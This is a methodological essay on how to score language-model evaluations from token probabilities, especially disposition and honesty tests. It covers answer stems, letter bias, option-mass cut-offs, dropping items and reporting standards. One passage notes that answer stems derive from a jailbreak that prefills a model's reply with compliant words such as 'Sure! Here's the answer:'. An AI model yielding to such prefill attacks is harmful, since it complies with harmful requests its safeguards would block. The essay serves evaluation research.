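Masking therefore favours options whose later tokens are improbable. In the example, the product is 0.8 × 0.01 for "Strongly agree" and 0.8 for "No".

The masked figure is right for predicting how a product that uses such software will behave. For any other purpose, the evaluator should compute the full-sequence probabilities and renormalise them. Sampling unrestricted replies and discarding those that match no option estimates the same quantity, with sampling noise.

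### Correcting for length

A full-sequence probability estimates how often the model would write that exact string. It tends to fall as the string gets longer, because every token multiplies it by a number below 1. A common correction takes the average log probability per token:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(v_i \mid x, v_{<i})$$

Suppose "Point out the mistake" has five tokens including the full stop, each with a probability of 0.5, and "Keep quiet" has two, each with a probability of 0.3. The full-sequence probabilities are 0.031 and 0.09, so the model would write "Keep quiet" about three times as often. Averaging per token instead gives 0.5 and 0.3, which favours "Point out the mistake".

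The corrected figure does not estimate how often the model would behave in a given way. Predictable words also inflate it. After "Point out the", for example, the word "mistake" is nearly certain, so it raises the average without showing any further preference for honesty. Dividing by the number of characters removes the dependence on how a vocabulary splits words, but predictable text still raises the score. The evaluator can avoid this problem by giving the options short labels, or by writing honest and deceptive options that are equally long and use equally common wording.

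### When the interface returns only 20 tokens

When an option is missing from the list of 20 tokens, Jian and colleagues give it part of the probability outside the list, subject to a cap. Let *r* be the probability outside the list, *K* the number of missing options and *V* the set of options on the list. Each missing option *u* receives

$$\tilde{p}_u = \min\Big(\frac{r}{K}, \; \min_{v \in V} p_v\Big)$$

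The second term is the cap, the probability of the least probable option on the list. The researchers then renormalise over all the options.

The cap is much looser than it needs to be. A token missing from the list cannot be more probable than the last token on it, so the true value satisfies

$$0 \le p_u \le \min\big(r, \; p_{(20)}\big)$$

where $p_{(20)}$ is the probability of the twentieth token. Suppose the listed tokens add up to 0.95, the twentieth has a probability of 0.002, A is on the list with 0.03 and B is missing. The formula gives B the smaller of 0.05 and 0.03, which is 0.03, so A's share is 0.50. But B cannot exceed 0.002, so A's true share is at least 0.03 / 0.032, or 0.94. The approximation has turned a strong preference into a tie. Jian and colleagues acknowledge that sharing out the residual mass puts no bound on an option's true probability.

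When an answer option was missing from their list of five tokens, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave it either the remaining probability or the smallest probability they had observed, whichever was smaller. If the smallest observed probability belongs to the last token on the list, this value is the highest probability the missing option could have. An evaluator can do better by computing the score at both ends of the option's possible range and reporting the interval, which is 0.94 to 1 in the example.

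If no option is on the list, Jian and colleagues assign all options equal probability. In a test of honesty, a model that always declined would then score 0.50, the same as a model evenly divided between honesty and deception. The evaluator should record such an item as unmeasured, or sample whole replies. All these problems shrink as the options' share of the probability grows, because *r* can then have little effect.

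### Answer stems

An answer stem is the usual way to raise a low option mass. Cappelletti and colleagues tested one on eight chat models and 14 multiple-choice benchmarks. They began each reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and read the letter probabilities after it. Average accuracy rose for every model, by between 1.8 percentage points for Ministral-8B and 25.9 for Gemma-2-9B. The results on MMLU for five of the models show how differently the stem worked:

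| Model | Letter is the top token, no stem | Letter is the top token, with stem | Accuracy, no stem | Accuracy, with stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 99.2% | 33.9% | 72.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5% | 99.3% | 63.1% | 68.4% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 85.9% | 97.0% | 68.9% | 69.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 27.6% | 61.9% | 65.1% | 66.0% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.7% | 41.2% | 76.4% | 79.7% |

A stem does not guarantee a high option mass. Even with one, Phi-4's most probable next token was something other than a letter on most questions. On Social IQa, which tests reasoning about social situations, the stem lowered the proportion of questions where Ministral-8B's most probable next token was a letter, from 94.3% to 71.5%. Adding a sentence to the prompt that told the model to answer only with an option was less reliable than the stem. It raised Gemma-2-9B's MMLU accuracy to 70.2%, nearly as high as the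 stem did, but lowered the accuracy of several other models.

These are good reasons to use a stem in a test of knowledge. A serious objection to using one in a disposition test is that it raises the option mass by changing the situation under study. The model now faces the shopkeeper's question together with a reply, apparently its own, that has already committed to choosing an option. An interviewer who tells a reluctant respondent to "just pick one" also gets more usable answers, but some of them are answers the person would not otherwise have given. In the shopkeeper item, replies that decline have a probability of 0.34 without a stem, and adding one nearly rules them out. The technique's history supports the comparison, since Cappelletti and colleagues adapted it from an attack that gets models to comply with harmful requests by starting their replies with words such as "Sure! Here's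 the answer:".

The objection can be stated exactly. The probability that a free response chooses A is a sum over all the ways the reply might open:

$$P(\text{chooses A}) = \sum_{o} P(o) \, P(\text{chooses A} \mid o)$$

With a stem, an evaluation measures the second factor for only one opening *o*. This matters little if the model would have opened that way in 95% of its replies. Gemma-2-9B usually began with a preamble like "The correct answer is", so a stem with those words would mostly supply text the model would have written anyway. If the model would have used the opening in one reply out of a million, the measurement describes a situation that hardly ever occurs. An evaluator can compute P(*o*) for any stem with one forward pass, and should prefer a stem that the model is likely to write itself.

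Stems can change the answer even when there is almost no residual mass to remove. Asked for a random number from 1 to 30, Qwen3-1.7B gave a bare valid number with a probability of almost 1 whether or not the reply began with "Answer: ". In Ansari's measurements, its most likely number was 12 without the stem, with a share of 0.81, and 15 with it, with a share of 0.99.

The wording of the stem also seems to matter more for moral questions than for factual ones. Cappelletti and colleagues repeated their tests with ten stems, from "I choose:" to long sentences about careful reflection, and concluded that accuracy is not very sensitive to the wording. This is clearly true on MMLU, where the standard deviation across stems was below one percentage point for every model, but on Moral Stories, a test of moral decision-making, it was between 2.8 and 9.0 points. Gemma-7B's accuracy on Moral Stories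 was 77.5% without a stem, 64.3% with the standard one and 70.4% on average across the ten. Of the benchmarks they used, Moral Stories is the most similar to a disposition test.

Cappelletti and colleagues also compared the stem with free responses that another model had classified, and found similar accuracies. But mismatches on individual items can cancel out in the overall accuracy, so an evaluator who wants to use a stem in place of free responses should still run some items without it and compare the two results item by item.

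### Letter and position bias

None of these rules removes a model's liking for a particular letter. This bias operates within the option set, and it can be severe when the option mass is high. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues illustrate their correction with a question about whether a person has given birth in the past year:

| Order | P(A) | P(B) | Option mass | Share of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
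| A is "Yes", B is "No" | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| A is "No", B is "Yes" | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.16 |

The letters receive nearly all of the probability in both orders, so discarding the other tokens does little harm. However, the share of "Yes" falls from 0.88 to 0.16 when the options are swapped, with an average of 0.52. Rotating the options corrects for this order effect, while an audit or a stem addresses the probability on other tokens. Neither approach solves the other problem, so an evaluation may need both.

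Swapping the two texts while A stays first changes both the letter and the position of each option. Averaging over the two orders removes letter bias and position bias but does not distinguish between them. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues separated them by also moving the letter A to other positions, and found that models still favoured A.

An evaluation should average the honest shares across the two answer orders if it aims to predict choices, and the log-odds if it aims to isolate the effect of the content. Suppose the content of an item favours honesty by 2 on the log-odds scale, and the letter A adds 3 to whichever option carries it. The log-odds of honesty are 5 when the honest option is A and −1 when it is B, so the honest shares are 0.99 and 0.27. The shares average 0.63, which is how often the model would choose the honest option if the order were random. The log-odds average 2,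 which corresponds to a share of 0.88 and recovers the preference without the letter bias, provided the letter adds the same amount in both orders.

A model that always picks A also has an average share of 0.50, but its shares in the two orders are 1 and 0, whereas a model with no preference has 0.50 in each. The evaluator should therefore look at the orders separately before describing a model as balanced. This matters for published comparisons with human opinion. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that after averaging, models looked most similar to whichever groups had the most evenly spread answers. GPT-4 was the model closest to the census data, but its answers were closer to that data than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of 25 questions.

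For ordered scales, the choice of labels can matter as much as the order. Lin asked for ratings with A meaning "not at all" and D meaning "nearly every day", and then with the letters reversed. The proportion of participants that a model flagged as depressed changed by a median of 21 percentage points, and by up to 85. Digits, which unlike letters have a natural place on a scale of severity, ranked participants better, with a median AUC of 0.78 compared with 0.71 for the letters and 0.66 for the reversed letters.

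### Matching the rule to the target

The table below omits per-token averages and division by a prior because neither estimates how often a model would give an answer. Every rule in the table assumes that the evaluator has rotated any labelled options.

| Target | Rule | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| How often replies open with a given token | Raw probability | Holds for one temperature and sampling rule |
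| How often the model writes a longer option in full | Full-sequence probability with an end-of-answer factor | Misses other wordings of the option |
| Overall share | Total probability of all replies that choose the option, from an audit | The letter's raw probability alone is only a lower bound |
| Decided share | Renormalised share, after adding up spelling variants | Answers outside the option set may divide differently |
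| Forced share | Renormalised share under the prompt or stem that will force the choice | Another prompt or stem may give another result |
| Output of software that masks tokens | Masked probability, step by step | Can reverse the preference in free responses |
| Average position on an ordered scale | Expected rating from the renormalised shares | Sensitive to the choice of labels |
| Change in preference between two conditions | Difference in log-odds | Option mass may be tiny, or differ between the conditions |

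## Should items with little option mass be dropped?

A model may put almost none of its probability on the permitted answers to some items, whichever normalisation the evaluator chooses. As a precaution, the evaluator can set a minimum option mass and drop every item below it. This makes sense if scores computed from tiny probabilities are worthless and the dropped items resemble the ones that remain, but either condition can fail.

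### Tiny probabilities can still be informative

Guo and colleagues computed renormalised scores from tiny probabilities in two tasks where they could check the scores against a known outcome. The first task is forecasting. A model reads a passage, writes a note about it of at most 32 words, and answers a multiple-choice question from the note alone. In a separate prompt, it sees the note and the question and forecasts how many of 100 such readers would answer correctly. The permitted replies are 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and the forecast is their expected value as a proportion:

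$$\frac{\sum_o \frac{o}{100} \, P(o)}{\sum_o P(o)}$$

Here *o* runs over the five numbers. Dividing by the option mass guarantees a forecast between 0.1 and 0.9, however little probability the model assigns to the five numbers. Good forecasts should be higher for the questions that the model answered correctly from its note.

The quoted question ends with an instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and the models followed it before making any forecast. Guo and colleagues ran 240 passages through three Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. An answer letter was the most probable first token on at least 233 passages for each model, and the median option mass was between $10^{-16}$ and $2 \times 10^{-11}$. The AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones averaged 0.493, no better than guessing. The forecasts also matched the models' overall accuracy poorly. The two smaller models favoured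 10 on more than 220 passages each, although both answered about two thirds of the questions correctly.

Guo and colleagues then began each reply with the answer stem "Out of 100 such readers, about". The median option mass rose above 0.9999 for every model, and the average AUC rose to 0.615. The 95% interval for the AUC gain runs from 0.045 to 0.199, which excludes zero but leaves the size of the gain uncertain. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the AUC rose from 0.523 to 0.604.

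Even when the options held nearly all the probability, the forecasts were poor probability estimates. Guo and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The stem reduced the Qwen3 average from 0.475 to 0.254, which is still slightly worse than the 0.250 from forecasting 50% every time.

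The second task is self-assessment. A model answers a question, then receives a new prompt containing the question and its answer, and must classify the answer as (A) True or (B) False. lm-polygraph, a software library for estimating language models' uncertainty, uses the probability that the reply begins with the word "True". The models usually began with a letter or a label instead. On 500 questions from MMLU, the median combined probability of "True" and "False" was at most $1.2 \times 10^{-10}$ for each Qwen3 model. On 500 questions from TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it was at most $5.1 \times 10^{-8}$.

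The table shows how well three scores separated the models' right answers from their wrong ones. Each figure is an AUC averaged over the three Qwen3 models.

| Score | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Raw probability of "True" | 0.503 | 0.473 |
| Share of "True" against "False" | 0.660 | 0.860 |
| Share of "A" against "B" after an answer stem | 0.632 | 0.868 |

Renormalising the probabilities of two almost impossible tokens worked about as well as adding a stem that raised the median option mass to nearly 1. On TriviaQA, the renormalised share also did better than all fourteen of the library's measures that need only one answer. The best of those had an AUC of 0.815.

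The raw probability failed because it combines the share with the option mass. If *M* is the option mass and *R* the share of "True", then

$$\ln P(\text{True}) = \ln M + \ln R$$

For the smallest Qwen3 model on MMLU, *R* alone had an AUC of 0.674. *M* had an AUC of 0.353, so it tended to be lower when the model was right, probably because the model was then more confident in the answer letter it was about to write. Their sum had an AUC of 0.423, which is worse than guessing. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the option mass tended to be higher when the model was right, and the raw probability did slightly better than the share (0.659 against 0.618). The option mass can therefore add information about whether an answer is right, but models differ in whether a higher mass goes with right or wrong answers.

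No minimum option mass could have separated the good scores from the bad ones. On TriviaQA, the smallest Qwen3 model had a median option mass of $6.4 \times 10^{-15}$, and its renormalised share had an AUC of 0.859. On the forecasting task, the largest Qwen3 model had a median option mass more than 2,000 times as high, but its AUC was 0.496.

The answer letters with a leading space also held almost none of the probability, but the ranking of the four letters was preserved. Taking the most probable spaced letter gave an accuracy of 97.5% when the notes included the answer and 41.7% when the notes were about an unrelated passage.

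Low option mass is therefore a sign that the model is about to write something other than one of the options, but option mass alone does not show whether a score is valid. In the forecasting task, deleting the quoted question's instruction raised the median option mass above 0.9998 for all three Qwen3 models, much as the stem did, but the average AUC was only 0.565.

These results are less encouraging for a disposition test, because without an answer key nobody can tell which of the two tasks an honesty score resembles. Even if the score ranks dilemmas correctly at a tiny option mass, it may be an inaccurate estimate of how often the model is honest.

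### Where published studies draw the line

Guo and colleagues call an option mass of 0.5 a "diagnostic floor" and describe a median below it as a collapse. At 0.5 or above, at least half of the probability is on tokens that begin an option. A cruder check, whether the most probable token begins an option, disagreed with this floor on only 13 of 1,024 readings.

The floor is a diagnostic, not a validated cut-off. In the self-assessment task, every TriviaQA item fell below it at the position where the renormalised share worked so well. An evaluation can also be above the floor while much of the probability is outside the answer options. For example, falcon-7b-instruct had a median option mass of 0.53 on the five numbers in the forecasting prompt with an answer stem.

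Wu and Shi (2026) used a lower threshold in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*. They asked models to rate a whistleblower's motives from 1 to 6 and excluded any rating for which the six digits had a combined probability below 0.20. In their first study, this removed between 23 and 40 of the 1,260 reference ratings in each run. They also declined to interpret any experimental setting in which more than 20% of the ratings fell below the threshold. This second rule is useful because it limits the share of ratings that can be missing from any setting they interpret.

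Wu and Shi preregistered the 0.20 cut-off before collecting the data, so they couldn't choose a value to suit their results, but this doesn't show that 0.20 is the right value. The cut-off also doesn't help when a whole condition fails. In one control, the scenario stated outright that the whistleblower had acted out of concern for others and reported the fraud to the authorities. The model produced no digit, so that control has no rating.

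Ansari used two cut-offs for option mass in the study of random numbers. The first, 0.0001, removed 1,247 of 12,325 rows of results. Below it, the renormalised shares are ratios of nearly zero quantities, which Ansari considers numerically meaningless. The second, 0.10, removed three combinations of model and prompt from the main analysis. Below it, the arithmetic may be sound, but the shares describe what the model does in the few cases where it follows the instruction.

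Numerical error is a weak reason to drop items with little option mass when the options are single tokens. Their share depends only on the difference between two logits, which can be computed about as precisely at an option mass of $10^{-10}$ as at 0.9. The good self-assessment scores came from probabilities far below 0.0001. Numerical error becomes a serious problem when software stores the probabilities with too few digits, or when a sampling rule has already set them to zero.

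The second reason is sound, as one of the three excluded cases shows. The base version of Mistral-7B had a distance from uniform of 0.061, which would have made it the most uniform model in the study, but it put only 2.7% of its probability on valid numbers. After the exclusion, the most uniform model was OLMo-2-7B, with a distance of 0.063 and an option mass of 0.995. Ansari published the excluded results beside the others, so readers can see that the cut-off changed which model came first.

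The choice of cut-off matters even within that study. Qwen3-0.6B had the lowest option mass that Ansari kept, between 0.112 and 0.273 depending on the range of numbers requested. Wu and Shi's cut-off of 0.20 would have removed this model at two of the five ranges, and a cut-off of 0.5 at all five.

An evaluator can set a less arbitrary cut-off by deciding how much error to accept. The score can differ from the decided share by at most the residual mass, so an accepted error of 0.05 requires an option mass of at least 0.95. A cut-off of 0.50 limits the error only to 0.50, and a cut-off of 0.20 limits it only to 0.80. Items that meet a strict cut-off need no audit, but missing it is no reason to delete the others, since their scores may still be good.

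### Dropping items changes the test

Dropping low-mass items is a form of complete-case analysis, which means deleting every case with missing data and analysing the rest. On a disposition test, the deleted items probably differ from those kept, because models often give no usable answer on sensitive subjects, as Qwen2.5-7B did on elections.

Imagine two models, J and K, with identical dispositions. If they choose either option, both are honest 90% of the time on five mild items and 50% of the time on five sensitive ones. Suppose also that the renormalised share is correct on every item. The models differ only in how readily they begin a reply with a letter:

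| Items | Honest share, J and K | Option mass, J | Option mass, K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five mild | 0.90 | 0.95 on each | 0.95 on each |
| Five sensitive | 0.50 | 0.95 on each | 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 |

With a minimum option mass of 0.5, J keeps all ten items and scores 0.70, while K loses the five sensitive items and scores 0.90. Dropping those items distorts K's score, which the low option mass alone had not done. An evaluator who compared the two scores would report that K is much more honest than J, but the only real difference is that K is less willing to answer sensitive questions with a single letter.

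If *d* is the fraction of items dropped, the error in the average is

$$d \, (\bar{s}_{\text{kept}} - \bar{s}_{\text{dropped}})$$

For K this is 0.5 × (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.20. The expression is the covariance formula for survey nonresponse when every item is either fully present or fully absent. The error would disappear if the cause of the low mass were unrelated to the content, for example if a software bug added a stray space to a random half of the prompts.

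The formula also shows why a high average option mass doesn't guarantee that the final score covers sensitive situations. An evaluator could truthfully report that K's options held 60% of the probability on average, and that every item in the final score had an option mass of 0.95. Readers couldn't tell from either figure that the evaluation had stopped testing those situations.

### Alternatives to deletion

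**Repairing the prompt.** If a fault in the prompt causes the low mass, the evaluator should fix it and rerun every item. Adding an answer stem is one repair, but in a disposition test it has the drawback of starting the model's reply for it. Rewriting the instructions avoids this. Guo and colleagues had a language model write a new forecasting prompt from a description of the task. The new prompt included an explanation that the instruction to answer with a letter was for the readers, and it ended with a list of the five permitted numbers. All three Qwen3 models then had a median option mass of almost exactly 1 without a stem. The average AUC was 0.593, compared with 0.493 for the original prompt and 0.615 with the stem.

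With the new wording, the option mass of three of the eight models tested stayed below 0.5, two because their chat templates omitted a space and one because its five options began with the same token. A repair should apply to every item and every model in a comparison. If the evaluator adds a stem only where the option mass is low, K will answer the sensitive items under a different prompt from J, and any difference between their scores may come from the prompt.

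Several repairs may raise the option mass equally but give different scores, as the stem and the deleted instruction did in the forecasting task. An evaluator without an answer key can use control items to choose between them. Before analysing any results, Wu and Shi compared prompt formats on statements with an obvious rating, such as "Dr Bauer is a physician" and "Dr Bauer is a fish", and on versions of their scenario that stated a malicious or a protective motive outright. They adopted the format that separated the two versions most widely among those with adequate option mass. Google's Gemma 4 12B gave average ratings of 4.90 to the true statements and 1.00 to the false ones, and its malice ratings were 2.06 for the malicious version and 1.01 for the protective one.

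An honesty test could use similar controls. The evaluator might run it once with a sentence telling the model to recommend honesty and once with a sentence telling it to recommend silence. If the honest share hardly changes between the two runs, the score is probably not measuring the recommendation. If the share is near 0 with the silence instruction and near 1 with the honesty instruction, the answer letters depend on what the model has been told to recommend, though they may still be inaccurate when it has no such instruction.

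The evaluator can compare models using only the items that every model passes. Here those are the five mild items, on which J and K both score 0.90, so the comparison is now correct. But the evaluator can claim only that the models are equally honest in mild situations. The set of shared items also shrinks as models are added. If each of 20 models fails on an independent random 5% of the items, only about 36% remain. The model that fails the most items has the most influence on which ones remain, so adding it can change the scores of all the others.

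Weighting each item by its option mass keeps every item but still favours the mild ones, as deletion does. K scores 0.82, which is closer to 0.70 than the 0.90 from deletion but still too high. J's score does not change, because all its items have the same option mass.

Survey researchers usually do the opposite and give extra weight to people from groups that responded less. An evaluator can do the same with categories of items fixed in advance. With a minimum option mass of 0.20, K still has all five mild items and three of the five sensitive ones. If each of those three counts as 5/3 of an item, the two categories regain their original balance and K's score is 0.70 again. The correction assumes that the remaining sensitive items resemble the dropped ones. It is impossible with a minimum of 0.5, which leaves no sensitive items to weight.

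An evaluator can keep the low-mass items and report worst-case bounds, which use every item without trusting the shares of the low-mass ones. J's average honest share must lie between 0.665 and 0.715, and K's between 0.49 and 0.89. The ranges overlap, so the evaluator cannot say which model is more honest. This is the right result, because the two models have identical dispositions. K's score with the low-mass items dropped, 0.90, is above K's range, so K's average could not be that high even if every unseen reply on all ten items were honest.

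Bounds also show where an audit would help most. The sensitive items account for 0.375 of the 0.40 gap between K's lowest and highest possible values, so sampling and classifying full replies to those five items would remove most of the uncertainty. The evaluator would need to generate more text for K than for J, but only for half of the test.

**Plotting the score against the cut-off.** If an evaluator does drop items, the score should appear for a range of cut-offs. These are K's scores under the four values from the published studies, while J scores 0.70 under all of them:

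| Minimum option mass | Items kept for K | K's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 10 | 0.70 |
| 0.10 | 9 | 0.72 |
| 0.20 | 8 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.90 |

The steady rise shows that K's less honest items also have less option mass, so the score depends on the cut-off. A flat line would be reassuring only over a range where raising the cut-off removes more items. In Ansari's main analysis, any cut-off from 0.03 to 0.11 removes the same three combinations of model and prompt, so stable results across that range would not show the effect of removing others.

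The plot should include the number of remaining items for each model, because the same cut-off can remove far more items for one model than for another. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) reports an example with a different kind of filter, which had each model judge its own answers and removed those where the probability behind the judgement was too close to one half. Qwen models mostly gave probabilities near 0 or 1, so they lost few answers, while OLMo gave many near one half. At the strictest setting, which removed everything between 0.2 and 0.8, only 14.0% of OLMo's mathematics answers remained. Comparing the models at that setting would have meant comparing them on mostly different questions.

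### How far did exclusion move a published result?

Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, tested how much their conclusions depended on how they treated unusable answers. Their benchmark measures cultural values with 225 short scenarios. Each has two defensible options, one closer to religious or obedient values and the other to secular or emancipative ones. Twenty models answered, most of them 30 times per scenario, and a model's score is the proportion of its choices that were the secular or emancipative option. The data are written answers rather than token probabilities, but the decision about what to exclude is the same.

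In the English version, 2,658 of 148,500 responses (1.79%) named neither option. Only 51 were explicit refusals, and the rest were blank or unreadable. Didenko and colleagues left all 2,658 out of their main analysis. In an alternative analysis, they replaced each one with the most common answer to the same scenario. They also varied whether to keep scenarios with fewer than five usable answers, whether to average over scenarios or pool all the responses, and whether to keep one duplicated scenario, running 48 specifications in total.

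They tracked Kendall's *W*, which measures how well several rankings agree. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and averages 0.25 for four random rankings. They ranked the 20 models separately in each of four roles, such as giving advice or acting on somebody's behalf, and in each of seven subject areas. Filling in the missing answers changed *W* by at most 0.0051. Under the other choices, *W* varied most for agreement between the four roles on the emancipative scale (0.716 to 0.741) and least for agreement between subject areas on the secular scale (0.4970 to 0.4976). None of these changes would alter the conclusion that the models keep broadly similar ranks.

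This is good evidence that the treatment of occasional missing answers did not matter for that conclusion, but much weaker evidence about scenarios that a model never answered. Four models accounted for 38 such cases, with 11 each for Alice AI LLM, YandexGPT and YandexGPT-Lite, and 5 for gpt-oss-120b. The alternative analysis filled in 1,518 missing responses and left 1,140 missing, which is exactly 30 attempts for each of the 38 cases. Evidently, when a model had never answered a scenario, the method had no most common answer to copy. So 43% of the missing responses stayed missing even in the analysis meant to replace them, and they were the ones most like the sensitive items that K loses.

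Kendall's *W* would also fail to reveal the error in K's score. If dropping scenarios raised one model's score by the same amount in every role, the model could move up to the same wrong rank in all four, and the rankings would still agree. Didenko and colleagues distinguish stable ranks from stable score levels. They found that the average score differed by 0.224 between roles, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the ranking of the models changed much less.

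YandexGPT left 11 of the 225 scenarios unanswered, so its overall score could vary by at most 11/225, or 0.049, depending on how those scenarios are scored. That is about a sixth of the gap between the lowest and highest scores in the study (0.551 and 0.839). A shift of this size is too small to move a model from one end of the ranking to the other, but it could change the model's place among close neighbours in the middle.

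## What should an evaluation publish alongside its score?

Didenko and colleagues published counts of missing responses, so readers can work out how far YandexGPT's score could move. An evaluation that publishes only a renormalised share doesn't give readers enough information to do this. Survey organisations once had a similar problem because each counted nonrespondents differently. They responded by setting reporting standards, many of which evaluators can adopt.

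### What survey standards ask for

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) has published rules on nonresponse since 1998. Its committees had reviewed more than two dozen schemes for classifying the outcomes of survey contacts and found no two exactly alike. AAPOR's *Standard Definitions* (2023), the tenth edition, uses four categories: completed interviews, eligible cases without an interview, cases of unknown eligibility, and ineligible cases. Researchers assign each sampled case to exactly one category and publish the full count. *Standard Definitions* also defines six response rates, from lowest to highest, which differ in how they treat partial interviews and cases of unknown eligibility.

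These rates count people or households, so item nonresponse affects them only through the definition of a complete interview. In one of AAPOR's examples, an interview is complete if the person answered more than 80% of the questions and partial if they answered 50% to 80%. Anything less is a break-off, which counts as a type of refusal. Researchers may choose other thresholds, but they must define them before collecting data and be able to justify them.

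The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology, an interagency committee of US government statisticians, issued *Best Practices for Nonresponse Bias Reporting* in 2023. CDC applied those guidelines in its nonresponse report on the 2022–2023 National Survey of Family Growth. The report describes the design features meant to limit nonresponse, gives weighted response rates, and looks for bias in several ways. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) likewise treats response rates as only a first step toward finding nonresponse error.

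### Which requirements carry over

The survey practice of accounting for every case also works well for answer probabilities. For each item, an evaluator can divide the total probability of 1 among replies that begin with an option token, replies that choose an option in another form, replies that decline, and probability that nobody has examined. Unexamined probability resembles a survey case of unknown eligibility, which AAPOR recommends cautiously assuming may be eligible. The evaluator should likewise keep unexamined probability in the total. Worst-case bounds then serve much the same purpose as the range of response rates in a survey.

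According to AAPOR's *Standard Definitions for Establishment Surveys* (2025), a companion for surveys of organisations, much of the debate over standardisation was about taking control away from researchers. AAPOR's rules fix the categories and formulas but let researchers set their own thresholds for a complete interview. The same approach seems sensible for option mass, where published cut-offs range from 0.0001 to 0.5.

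Contact rates do not apply to model evaluations, because a model always receives the question. Survey weights have an equivalent only if the evaluator drew the items from a larger pool in which some items were more likely to be selected than others.

When interviewers try the same person several times, AAPOR tells them to record the most informative outcome, so a refusal followed by an interview counts as an interview. Applying this rule to model evaluations would do harm, because an evaluator would resample until the model produced a letter and then record only the letter, which would remove the refusals from the results.

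### The procedure in order

The order of the steps keeps the evaluator from choosing a method because of the score it gives:

1. State the target: the overall share, the decided share or the forced share.
2. Fix the prompt, the option strings and the scored position, and save the prompt exactly as the model receives it.
3. Run the six checks listed below.
4. Audit the residual mass by sampling continuations and classifying them.
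5. Choose the normalisation, the treatment of refusals and any minimum option mass, and write them down with a date.
6. Compute the scores, the worst-case bounds and the sensitivity results, and repeat the audit on a random sample of test items from each topic and condition.

Steps 3 and 4 reveal which option the model prefers, so they should use pilot items that do not count toward the score. The audit in step 6 needs a random sample because replies to the items with the lowest option mass may differ from replies to other items.

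Guo and colleagues propose these six checks, each of which addresses a failure in their experiments:

1. Measure the option mass at the scored position. If the median is below 0.5, most of the probability is outside the options on at least half of the items.
2. Find the most probable token in the whole vocabulary. An answer letter where the evaluator asked for a number suggests that the model is answering another question.
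3. Let the model continue freely from the scored position, and read what it writes.
4. Confirm that the options begin with different tokens when they follow the actual prompt.
5. Inspect the last characters of the prompt, and test whether a space or line break is missing.
6. Try an answer stem, repeat the other checks with it in place, and test again whether the score tracks its target.

For the first check, an evaluation should publish the lowest option masses as well as the median. With an answer stem, Mistral-7B-Instruct had a median option mass of 0.99 on 64 forecasting items, but seven items were below 0.5 and the lowest was 0.002. For the fourth check, the evaluator must tokenise each option together with the prompt. For two of the seven models, tokenising the options separately made them all begin with the same word-boundary token, so the supposed option mass was the probability of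 that token.

A fix that looks reasonable can also fail. Guo and colleagues put the quoted question between BEGIN and END markers and asked the model not to answer it, but 43 of Qwen3-4B's 64 items stayed below 0.5, compared with two when they used the stem.

The sixth check is the hardest to apply to a disposition because there is no answer key, so control items and free responses have to take its place. The checks also require the probabilities of chosen tokens at a chosen position, which many hosted models don't provide.

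### What to publish

Besides the score, an evaluation should publish:

- the distribution of option mass for each model, topic and condition, including the lowest values;
- the refusal rate as a result of its own, for every group or condition that the evaluation compares, as Kashif and colleagues recommend;
- how many items the evaluator dropped for each model, and why;
- the score under each treatment of refusals and each cut-off;
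- agreement with free responses, as both a mismatch rate and a signed difference, because mismatches can cancel;
- the unnormalised probability of every option on every item, with the most probable tokens outside the option set.

Imagine two models, Alder and Birch, that take an honesty test of 200 items. Honesty costs nothing on 100 of them and has a cost on the other 100. To keep the arithmetic simple, each model has the same probabilities on all items of one type. This is the completed table:

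| Result | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and deceptive letters, no cost | 0.72 and 0.08 | 0.72 and 0.18 |
| Honest and deceptive letters, with a cost | 0.28 and 0.12 | 0.40 and 0.40 |
| Option mass, no cost | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Option mass, with a cost | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| **Mean renormalised share** | **0.80** | **0.65** |
| **Worst-case bounds on the overall share** | **0.50 to 0.90** | **0.56 to 0.71** |
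| Items with an option mass below 0.5 | 100 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Renormalised share without those items | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Written replies that decline, no cost | 2% | 0% |
| Written replies that decline, with a cost | 30% | 4% |
| Honest written replies, refusals excluded | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Honest written replies, refusals counted as not honest | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Honest written replies, refusals counted as not deceptive | 0.76 | 0.66 |
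| Renormalised share minus decided share | 0.11 | 0.00 |

On renormalised shares, Alder is clearly more honest than Birch, with a lead of 0.15. The bounds don't settle which model is more honest, because Alder's range contains all of Birch's. The audit narrows the uncertainty, but the order still depends on which written replies are counted. Alder leads by 0.04 among replies that choose an option, while Birch leads by 0.04 among all replies. With 20 written replies per item, the standard error of Birch's lead is about 0.01, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain it.

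The table also shows how much an evaluator could gain by choosing a method after seeing the results. Alder's score could be 0.60, 0.69, 0.76, 0.80 or 0.90, and each figure has some justification.

### Coverage reporting in a study of yes-no bias

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) is an example of detailed reporting. The study put 20 moral dilemmas to ten models in 23 configurations, using a total of 1,353,104 requests. For each configuration and test, its coverage tables list how many replies were planned, received and successfully read, and how many dilemmas the result is based on.

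The main yes-no test asks each question in four matched versions. The model says whether it approves or opposes an action, and either "yes" or "no" comes first in the instructions. A block counts as complete only if all four replies are readable, and Huang never fills in a missing one. Four of the configurations show how much this can matter:

| Model and setting | Planned replies | Readable | Complete blocks |
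|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning effort | 6,912 | 65% | 542 of 1,728 (31%) |
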